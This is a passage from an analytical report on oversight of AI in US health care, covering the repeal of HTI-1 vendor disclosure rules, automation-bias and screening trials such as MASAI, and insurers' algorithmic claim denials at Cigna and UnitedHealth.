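| Source attribute | Vendor's entry | What the hospital can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and funding | The vendor, from its own funds | The company selling the tool also paid for its development |
| Intended use | Prompts a nurse to assess an adult inpatient | Nobody designed it for children or to start treatment by itself |
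| Training data | 300,000 stays at three large teaching hospitals | Its own patients may be older and have different illnesses |
| Demographic inputs | Age and sex, but not race | It has to check whether using age and sex disadvantages anyone |
| Performance in test data | AUC of 0.81 | The tool worked fairly well at the hospitals that supplied the data |
| Fairness in test data | AUC of 0.82 for white patients and 0.74 for Black patients | The tool ranks Black patients' risk less accurately |
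| External validation | Not available | Nobody has shown that it works anywhere else |
| Monitoring | Vendor reviews performance once a year | A fault could last for months unless the hospital looks for it |

This table helps the committee that decides whether to switch the tool on, but not a nurse responding to an alert. The missing external validation and the weaker result for Black patients are both good reasons to test the tool locally first. The hospital could run the model for three months without showing alerts to staff, then compare its scores with the patients' diagnoses.

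The test would also show how many alerts the hospital should expect, which the entry leaves out. HTI-1 did not prescribe a particular measure of performance, and the number of alerts can't be determined from an AUC alone. If 100 of 2,000 patients developed sepsis during the trial and the tool flagged 400 patients, including 60 of the 100, it would have raised 340 false alarms and missed 40 cases. The committee could then decide whether the hospital had enough nurses to respond to the alerts.

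### The repeal

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after vendors had to start complying with the requirements, ONC published a proposal to remove them. The proposed rule, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, invited comments until 27 February 2026. It proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revising seven more, including the one on AI (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026).

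ONC finalised a smaller version of the proposal on 26 October 2026. The final rule removed 14 criteria and revised seven, but kept the proposed repeal of the AI requirements. Vendors no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date, or manage the risks of their predictive models under federal audit, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

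The government gave several reasons:

- **Clinicians rarely used the information.** Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.
- **Compliance was expensive.** ONC argued that the burden discouraged investment. It expects the whole of HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure also covers the 20 other criteria that the rule removed or revised.
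- **Other rules cover the risks.** ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.
- **The White House wanted less regulation.** HTI-5 carries out two executive orders on deregulation and competition, as the opening of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) explains.

Most commenters on the AI requirements wanted to keep them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the repeal, accepts that few clinicians read the entries at the bedside. But it points out, as some commenters did, that the main readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. In its letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. A food label can likewise help a school canteen's buyer even if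 no pupil reads it.

ONC's argument about other rules is also weaker than it looks. Many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's device review, and hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model, which lacked FDA clearance. The discrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. HTI-1 required vendors to disclose several of these inputs. After the repeal, hospitals will still have this duty, but vendors will no longer have to give them the information they need to comply.

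By contrast, ONC kept all 13 privacy and security criteria it had proposed removing, after most commenters objected. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter that supports the outcome, reports that small and rural providers were especially worried because they had the least power to get such features written into contracts. They have the same disadvantage in getting information about AI. A large hospital group can insist on seeing the test results before it buys, whereas a 60-bed hospital will probably get the vendor's standard contract.

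Vendors had an interest in the repeal. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations. Kahn-Freund and Teubner would have expected an industry to oppose a rule that cost it money, though in this case the administration was also already committed to deregulation.

### Did disclosure change any decisions?

There is little published evidence that the source attributes led hospitals to reject, adjust or switch off a model, but this does not show that they were useless. Vendors had been under the duty for only twelve months when ONC proposed to end it, and medical journals rarely report a committee's decision not to buy a product. Japan's duty of loyalty for company directors would also have looked like a failure even thirty years after it was introduced.

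The best information on hospitals' use of predictive models comes from before HTI-1 took effect. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. It found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models and that 79 percent of those got models from the supplier of their health record software, so the rule was aimed at the right companies.

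Among the hospitals using models, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44 percent had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to have done local tests if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed their own models. The hospitals reported this themselves and could answer yes after a brief check of one model, so the share that tested thoroughly may well be lower.

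These differences make the repeal more worrying. Hospitals that test models themselves can measure performance without the vendor's help. Poorer and independent hospitals depend more on what the vendor tells them but are less likely to have specialists who can interpret an AUC. The source attributes could have helped them only if someone explained the entries or if an entry plainly showed that information was missing, such as "not available".

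Even a complete entry would not have replaced local testing. In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital trains on its own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 inpatient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These results are much better than Michigan's, but performance still varied considerably between institutions, and the model produced many alerts, most of them false. The study recommends that hospitals validate the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts. Because the new model is different at every site, a single national figure from the vendor is even less informative about how it will perform at a particular hospital.

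Epic's new version appeared 17 months after the study by Wong and colleagues and more than two years before vendors had to comply with HTI-1. Epic may have planned the improvement anyway, so the timing does not prove that criticism led to it. Still, an independent test that anyone could read is a more plausible cause than a disclosure form. HTI-1 did not require vendors to have such tests done, only to disclose when there were none.

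### The Joint Commission's guidance

With the federal requirement ending, hospitals can look to the Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits most US hospitals. In September 2025 it issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends seven things:

1. policies on AI and a body to oversee them
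2. protection of patients' privacy, and openness with patients about AI
3. data security
4. continuing checks on the quality of AI tools
5. confidential, voluntary reporting of safety incidents
6. assessment of risks and bias
7. training for staff

The guidance goes further than HTI-1 in some respects. It covers tools from any source, including those a hospital builds itself, and calls for the hospital to keep checking them after they go into use. It also recommends telling patients when AI directly affects their care. HTI-1 specified what the vendor had to disclose but did not require the hospital to use the information.

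The guidance is not binding, and a hospital cannot lose its accreditation for ignoring it, because the Joint Commission did not include it in its accreditation standards. The two organisations planned to follow it with more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. The Joint Commission could put pressure on hospitals to follow the recommendations by adding them to its standards, since accreditation is one of the main ways for a hospital to qualify for Medicare payments. Its inspectors would then need to check how a hospital's models perform. They might instead accept the existence of a committee as proof that it works, as the judges in Edelman's research did.

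Neither a hospital nor an aid agency can make a vendor hand over its test results. A hospital can require the 31 attributes in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again with every update. Aid agencies have to negotiate with suppliers in the same way under SAFE AI, and small agencies have the same difficulty getting what they ask for.

### Patients who never learn about the model

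A patient can benefit from information that only the hospital sees, just as airline passengers benefit from inspection reports they never read. This works only if the hospital understands the information, shares the patient's goals, and can act on it.

For a sepsis alert, the hospital's interests are close to the patient's, since missed sepsis is bad for both. The hospital can also raise the threshold or turn the alert off without replacing its record software. The hospital's and patients' interests differ more for a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. A clinic may use it to double-book those patients, which keeps the doctors busy but means a longer wait if both patients come. Patients who have missed appointments before, perhaps because they had no car or could not leave work, would do most of this extra waiting. An accurate description of the model could fully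 satisfy the hospital even though these patients wait longer.

Telling patients that a hospital uses AI is not enough to protect them from harm, and testing the model protects them much better. Someone with a high fever cannot compare sepsis models and is unlikely to look for another hospital. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, but a patient who learns only that the hospital uses AI still does not know whether it works.

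Patients need the information more after something has gone wrong. Suppose the rural hospital's model gives a Black woman with sepsis a low score and she receives antibiotics six hours late. Her record contains no alert showing that software was involved, so her family may blame the delay on a busy night. Even under HTI-1, they would have had no right to see the entry showing the weaker result for Black patients, though a lawyer who knew about the model could have tried to obtain it in court. After 28 December, the vendor may never have written that entry.

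## Human oversight of AI in clinical practice

Even a hospital that understands its AI software well relies on a doctor or nurse to notice when the software is wrong about a particular patient. The World Health Organization (WHO) has restated the general principle of human oversight as the protection of autonomy, which covers clinicians' control over medical decisions and patients' control over their own care. Medical researchers can also test oversight by randomly assigning patients to different forms of it and comparing their outcomes, which aid agencies can rarely do.

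### WHO's principle of autonomy

WHO (2021) published six principles in its first global report on AI in health: protect autonomy; promote well-being, safety and the public interest; ensure transparency and explainability; foster responsibility and accountability; ensure inclusiveness and equity; and promote AI that is responsive and sustainable. ITU (2022), the UN's telecommunications agency, endorsed the same six in a document with no mandatory provisions.

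WHO's list covers human oversight mostly under autonomy rather than as a separate principle. It holds that people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. Clinicians need enough information to use AI safely, patients should understand how it is used in their care, and informed consent should protect their data. The principle of accountability adds points of human supervision before and after the algorithm, and a way for people harmed by its decisions to question them and obtain redress.

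In medical ethics, respect for autonomy has traditionally concerned the patient, who may refuse even life-saving surgery. WHO's version of the principle also protects the clinician's judgement from being overridden by AI. Protecting the clinician's judgement usually protects the patient's autonomy too, but not always. Suppose a model recommends surgery for a man with back pain, and his surgeon rejects the recommendation without mentioning it. The surgeon has overseen the AI, which would satisfy most general AI principles. But the man might have wanted the operation, and he never learned that the model had recommended it. WHO's principle would require the surgeon to tell him what part the AI played.

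WHO followed the principles in 2024 with guidance on large multimodal models, which accept text, images and other data and can perform tasks they were not trained for. WHO warns that doctors who hand over routine work may lose the skill to confidently overrule a model or to work without it when the network fails. Patients may also be unable to refuse AI once it is part of ordinary care and the clinic offers no alternative. Rohingya refugees faced a similar problem when they needed a registration card to get food.

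The WHO guidance assigns specific jobs to more people than the OECD principles do. WHO says medical schools and health ministries should train clinicians to avoid automation bias, and independent auditors should examine widely used models after release and publish the results by age, race and disability. Clinicians and patients could sit on "human oversight colleges" that check whether hospitals use the models properly. WHO also suggests that governments consider no-fault compensation, so that injured patients would not have to prove whether the developer, hospital or doctor was to blame.

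None of this is binding, and WHO does not explain how to tell whether a clinician is really in control. For example, a radiologist who agrees with the software all day may be using an excellent product or may have stopped checking its output.

### Automation bias among radiologists

Dratsch and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on automation bias in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

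| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment can't show how often radiologists make such errors in hospitals. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a radiologist would see in practice, and no patient depended on the answers.

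When the AI misses a cancer, the radiologist has no suggestion to disagree with, so an override button is little use, as with families missing from an aid list. A smaller study of ten British breast-screening readers suggests that these omissions may be just as dangerous as wrong suggestions. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it.

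Training is the usual remedy, and both WHO and the EU AI Act rely on clinicians being aware of the problem. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some got advice from a language model with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who got the unaltered advice. The course did not remove this effect. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

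Showing the model's reasons may not help either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same bad advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. But a faulty model can give the same bad advice in hundreds of hospitals, whereas a human expert's mistake affects one.

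Evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming, though harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments, but could not distinguish the notes of specialists who had its help from the notes of those who did not. The specialists may have used the chatbot critically, or they may have ignored it, in which case patients would be protected from its errors but would not benefit from its help.

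### The MASAI breast screening trial

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. Breast radiologists are scarce, so the MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed two readers.

The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. At least one radiologist still read every woman's scan, but most scans had one fewer reader than before.

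Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard double reading. The final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and Sánchez summarises the earlier reports on detection and workload.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
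|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the trial's main measure because they show what screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 percent. The estimate was a 12 percent fall, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so the method narrowly passed.

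Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group had fewer of these interval cancers (82 compared with 93), but a difference of that size could easily be chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the reduction nonsignificant. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48). Those counts are encouraging, but the trial was not designed to test them.

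The evidence for the higher detection rate is much stronger, but its value to patients is less certain. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have made a woman ill, and finding one exposes her to treatment she did not need. Detecting these cancers also raises the measured sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The extra cancers were mostly small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes, and the European panel took them as a sign of benefit. That is plausible, but some small invasive cancers also grow slowly, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

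Even so, MASAI is the best evidence in medicine that less human checking can be safe. Judging oversight by the number of people involved would have made the new method look worse for most of the women. The trial also helps show how much the automation bias found in laboratory studies matters in practice. Radiologists who saw a low score may well have looked less carefully, and some may have missed a cancer as a result, but the trial's figures include any such mistakes as well as the cancers that the software helped radiologists find.

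In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, counts the MASAI trial's size and real-world setting among its strengths. But the trial tested one product in one national programme. Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, and the study's leader, Kristina Lång, told Lund University that starting mostly requires connecting the software to existing systems. That may be technically true, but a region that bought a different product, or raised the score at which a second radiologist reads the scan, would be using a method that MASAI did not test.

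### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI helped doctors find adenomas. In the first, with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients when they used AI, compared with 40.4 percent when they didn't. In the second, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1 and 20.3 percent. Most of the additional adenomas in the first trial were small.

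In a 2025 retrospective study of four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. The difference was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had recorded.

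If the doctors had come to rely on the marks, WHO's fear about lost skills would have come true within three months. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to regular AI use, and other things may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that doctors may have found less because they were busier. Counting the examinations with AI, the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may also have differed. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal that does not show whether the loss lasts or occurs in other specialties.

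In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better when they later worked independently than doctors who had trained without it. The study covered only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could explain the result. Still, a beginner may learn from the AI's marks what an adenoma looks like, while an expert may only become less watchful. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial, addresses this question by comparing doctors with different levels of experience. It also notes that recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the gains reported in early randomised trials.

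Suppose both effects are real, and a clinic uses AI for half its patients, perhaps because it can afford only one system for two examination rooms. Detection might rise by 9 to 14 percentage points in that half and fall by 6 in the other. On average, the clinic would find adenomas in roughly 1 to 4 more patients out of every 100 and could report an improvement, although half its patients would be worse off.

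### When doctors do worse than the model

Human oversight helps only if people correct more errors than they introduce. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez considers the most rigorous test so far, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. All had the usual reference sources, and half also had GPT-4. The median score was 74 percent without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

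The doctors had access to an AI system that diagnosed more accurately than they did, but using it barely improved their diagnoses. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not examine why. The trial also used only six written cases, so someone had already examined the patients, decided what mattered and written it down, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

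GPT-4 dates from 2023, and doctors can now use far stronger models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial that found a modest benefit from GPT-4 when doctors received information about the patient step by step. The paper's own study tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while doctors questioned a simulated patient, and it found a sign of over-reliance. So doctors can reject good advice in one setting and accept bad advice in another, and telling them to trust AI more, or less, would fix only one of these problems.

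The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a doctor to improve accuracy by overriding it. Suppose a model is wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases. A doctor who corrects 50 of these errors but also changes 90 correct answers leaves 120 patients with a wrong diagnosis, 40 more than the model would have alone. If she changed only 20 correct answers, the total would fall to 50, and her oversight would be worth having. But if a better model were wrong in only 10 cases, changing 20 correct answers would double the number of errors, even if she caught all 10 of the model's mistakes.

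This is a good argument against letting doctors override a proven model on a hunch, but not against letting them override it at all. A model can perform well on average and still fail badly in some cases, perhaps because a hospital's patients differ from those in the model's training data. Errors also differ in seriousness, and preventing one death may justify several unnecessary blood tests. Some overrides are not about accuracy. A model may correctly calculate that another round of chemotherapy would extend a woman's life by two months, but she may prefer to spend her remaining time at home. Under WHO's principle, she makes that decision, however accurate the model is.

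Fear of lawsuits can bias a doctor toward accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. Daniel Sokol reported in an opinion article that, by September 2026, the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. He advised doctors who accept or reject an AI recommendation to record a reason other than the fact that the AI made it. Such a record would help a patient's lawyer as well as the doctor, but writing it takes time.

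### Penda Health and AI that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, which runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi, the clinician does the work first and a language model then looks for mistakes, which reverses the usual arrangement.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. Penda's first system used decision trees in the patient record to remind staff about common conditions, but fixed rules could not cover the variety of patients. Penda then tried an early language model assistant. Care improved in some respects, but Penda needed a tool that would step in at the important moments without tiring staff with alerts.

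The result, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes at set points in the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for something the clinician may want to consider, and red for a possible danger that the clinician must review. The clinician still makes the decision.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. This is stronger evidence than a test on written cases, because the patients were real and the clinicians were as busy as usual.

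The Penda study has weaknesses. The doctors who looked for errors worked from clinicians' notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped run the study. Penda also had to actively encourage its staff before they made good use of the tool, so a clinic that installed it without that encouragement might see little benefit.

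*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes *ScreenTrustCAD*, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI score was high enough, the scan went to a meeting of radiologists even when both readers had passed it. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, and adding the AI as a third reader raised the number to 269. One radiologist plus the AI found 261, and the AI alone would have found 246. Radiologists at the meeting still decided which women to call back, so even the figure for the AI alone depends on human judgment.

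### Comparing the three designs

| Design | Example | Main danger to patients |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every output | AI marks in colonoscopy, GPT-4 advice | The person accepts errors or stops looking for what the AI missed |
| People check selected outputs more closely | MASAI | A dangerous case gets a low score |
| AI checks the person | AI Consult, AI as third reader | Staff ignore the alerts, or become careless because they expect one |

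Checking every output sounds like the safest of the three arrangements, and most general principles seem to be written for it. It works best when the clinician can verify an output faster than she could have produced it. A doctor who sees a box around a possible adenoma only has to look inside the box. A fluent paragraph that diagnoses a rare disease is much harder to check, because the doctor has to redo most of the reasoning. In that case she should at least form her own opinion before reading the model's output. She also needs time, and enough recent practice without AI to trust her own judgment when it differs from the output.

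Selective checking depends almost entirely on how well the score ranks cases. The software in MASAI ranked scans well enough for most to need only one reader. If the University of Michigan's hospital had used Epic's first sepsis model to decide which patients a nurse should examine, nurses would not have examined most of the patients with sepsis. The institution also has to follow up the cases that people checked less. The Swedish researchers in MASAI could do this because they could trace the women's later cancers. An emergency department that sent low-scoring patients home would have to find out which of them became seriously ill, and many never come back to the same hospital.

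A hospital can also remove the individual check. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes of a system that looks for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. It detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of patients without the disease. In a town with no eye specialist, patients may otherwise get no examination. Without the individual check, people oversee the system as a whole by approving it and monitoring its results. This still fits WHO's wording about control of health systems, but it fits the part about medical decisions less well.

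When AI checks clinicians' work, they keep practising their skills and form their judgements without the model's influence. If the software fails to raise an alert, the patient should still receive roughly the same care as without it. This makes the design attractive where staff are overworked or far from specialist help. The design requires a low rate of false alarms, since staff who have dismissed many pointless alerts will probably dismiss the next one. Staff also need to be able to act on an alert, because a warning that a child needs a blood test does little good in a clinic without a laboratory.

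Unlike selective checking, this design saves no staff time and usually requires more. A health service short of radiologists therefore has a good reason to prefer the MASAI approach, but a service that mainly wants to cut costs should not prefer it before anyone has tested the score. The temptation to use selective checking too early is greater when an institution gains from the decision itself, as an insurer can when it refuses to pay for treatment.

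Whichever design a hospital chooses, it needs a way to notice when oversight has stopped working. Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with the AI and regularly testing their performance without it, but acknowledges that nobody has validated either measure. The disagreement rate is ambiguous, since a radiologist who disagrees with 1 percent of outputs may be inattentive or may have very good software. To tell which, the hospital would have to check which was right when the radiologist and the software disagreed, and review a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

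## Human review of AI in health insurance decisions

A health insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for treatment saves money unless the patient objects, whereas a doctor gains nothing from missing a cancer. To prevent unfair refusals, many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. This is a form of human oversight, but the reviewing doctor usually works for the insurer, and a signature doesn't show whether they read the file.

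Insurers can refuse to cover a treatment before or after the patient receives it. Under prior authorisation, the patient's doctor must get the insurer's approval first, and a refusal may mean the patient goes without the treatment. In other cases the insurer decides afterwards, and a denial leaves the patient with the bill. Either decision may depend on medical necessity, meaning whether this patient needs this treatment. A computer can safely reject a claim with the wrong billing code, but judging medical necessity usually takes some knowledge of the patient.

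### Cigna's PxDx system

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. Cigna had a list, called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. If a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for denial, and Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

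PxDx was a matching algorithm more than ten years old, not a modern AI model that learns from data. A better algorithm might have wrongly flagged fewer claims, but doctors who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would still have missed its remaining mistakes.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody loses care, since the review happens after treatment. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. Cigna's point about care is fair, although patients still had to pay for tests they thought their insurance covered. The records do not show how many denials were wrong.

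Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. He won only when a reviewer from outside Cigna ruled in his favour, seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

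The system also changed which claims were worth denying. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse and a doctor checked, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would let it reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. At a few hundred dollars each, proper reviews would have cost Cigna more than the denials saved, so a duty to read each file would have protected many of these patients by making it cheaper to pay their claims than to deny them.

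The Hospitalist reported that Cigna members sued in California, where insurers must give each claim a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna was still contesting the case in September 2026.

### How many reviewers real oversight takes

The number of reviewers an insurer needs is the number of cases per day, multiplied by the minutes each case takes, divided by the minutes each reviewer has. Cigna's 300,000 denials over about 40 working days come to 7,500 a day. If a doctor can spend six hours a day reading files, the results are as follows:

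| Time per file | Files per doctor per day | Doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 18,000 | 1, for less than half the day |
| 2 minutes | 180 | 42 |
| 5 minutes | 72 | 105 |
| 15 minutes | 24 | 313 |

One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. At five minutes each, that would have been full-time work for 42 people.

The reading times are assumptions. Two minutes may be enough to review a denial for a blood test, while a decision to end someone's nursing care could take much longer than 15 minutes. But a regulator can use the same calculation to detect cursory review without opening any files, because an insurer knows how many denials it issues and how many hours its reviewers work. The calculation cannot show that a review was good, since a doctor with plenty of time may still defer to the software, as radiologists did in experiments on automation bias.

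### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. About half of those covered get their benefits through private insurance plans called Medicare Advantage. In November 2023, members of UnitedHealth's plans sued the company over a program called nH Predict. The program estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need to stay in a nursing facility by comparing the patient with similar past patients.

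The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), a critical account by a former insurance executive, reports that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from its rigid criteria. They also allege that when patients won an appeal, the company immediately issued another denial. According to the complaint, patients who appealed won more than 90 percent of the time, which is the source of the "90 percent error rate" often attributed to nH Predict. But the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals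 and 18 reversals, which provide little evidence about the other 9,980 denials.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning a patient's discharge. Care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, also use it to help decide when to review a case. They can approve further care, but only medical directors, who are licensed physicians, can deny it. UnitedHealth says the directors assess each patient individually without relying on nH Predict.

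naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that does this work, has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. If each coordinator referred one case a day, a director would receive about 16 and could spend 22 minutes on each. At five referrals a day, that would fall to just over four minutes. Unlike Cigna's records, these staffing figures do not rule out real review.

nH Predict could still influence denials without replacing the doctor. If its estimate leads a coordinator to review a patient on day 17, the director may end coverage on day 17 without ever seeing the estimate. Potter also cites internal documents that set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected length. Such a target would put pressure on staff whatever the formal rules said about who could deny care.

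The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving claims, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, rest on UnitedHealth's promise in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore sue over a written promise of human oversight, but not for a general right to it. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they argue that members paid premiums for human review and did not get it.

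In a second ruling, *Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota made UnitedHealth hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a strong reason to investigate further, but naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived with the software, so any of them could have caused the increase.

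No court has found that nH Predict made coverage decisions, and the March 2026 order expressly left that question for later. UnitedHealth repeated its denials that September in *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other members. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) expects the case to be ready for trial around December 2027.

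### What newer rules require beyond a signature

Federal and state rules now require a human reviewer and specify what the reviewer must consider. The federal rule for Medicare Advantage took effect in January 2024, after Lokken's denial, and California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect a year later. Other states then adopted similar rules.

| Rule | What it demands | Who enforces it |
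|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | The insurer must consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. | The federal Medicare agency, through audits, fines and limits on enrolling new members |
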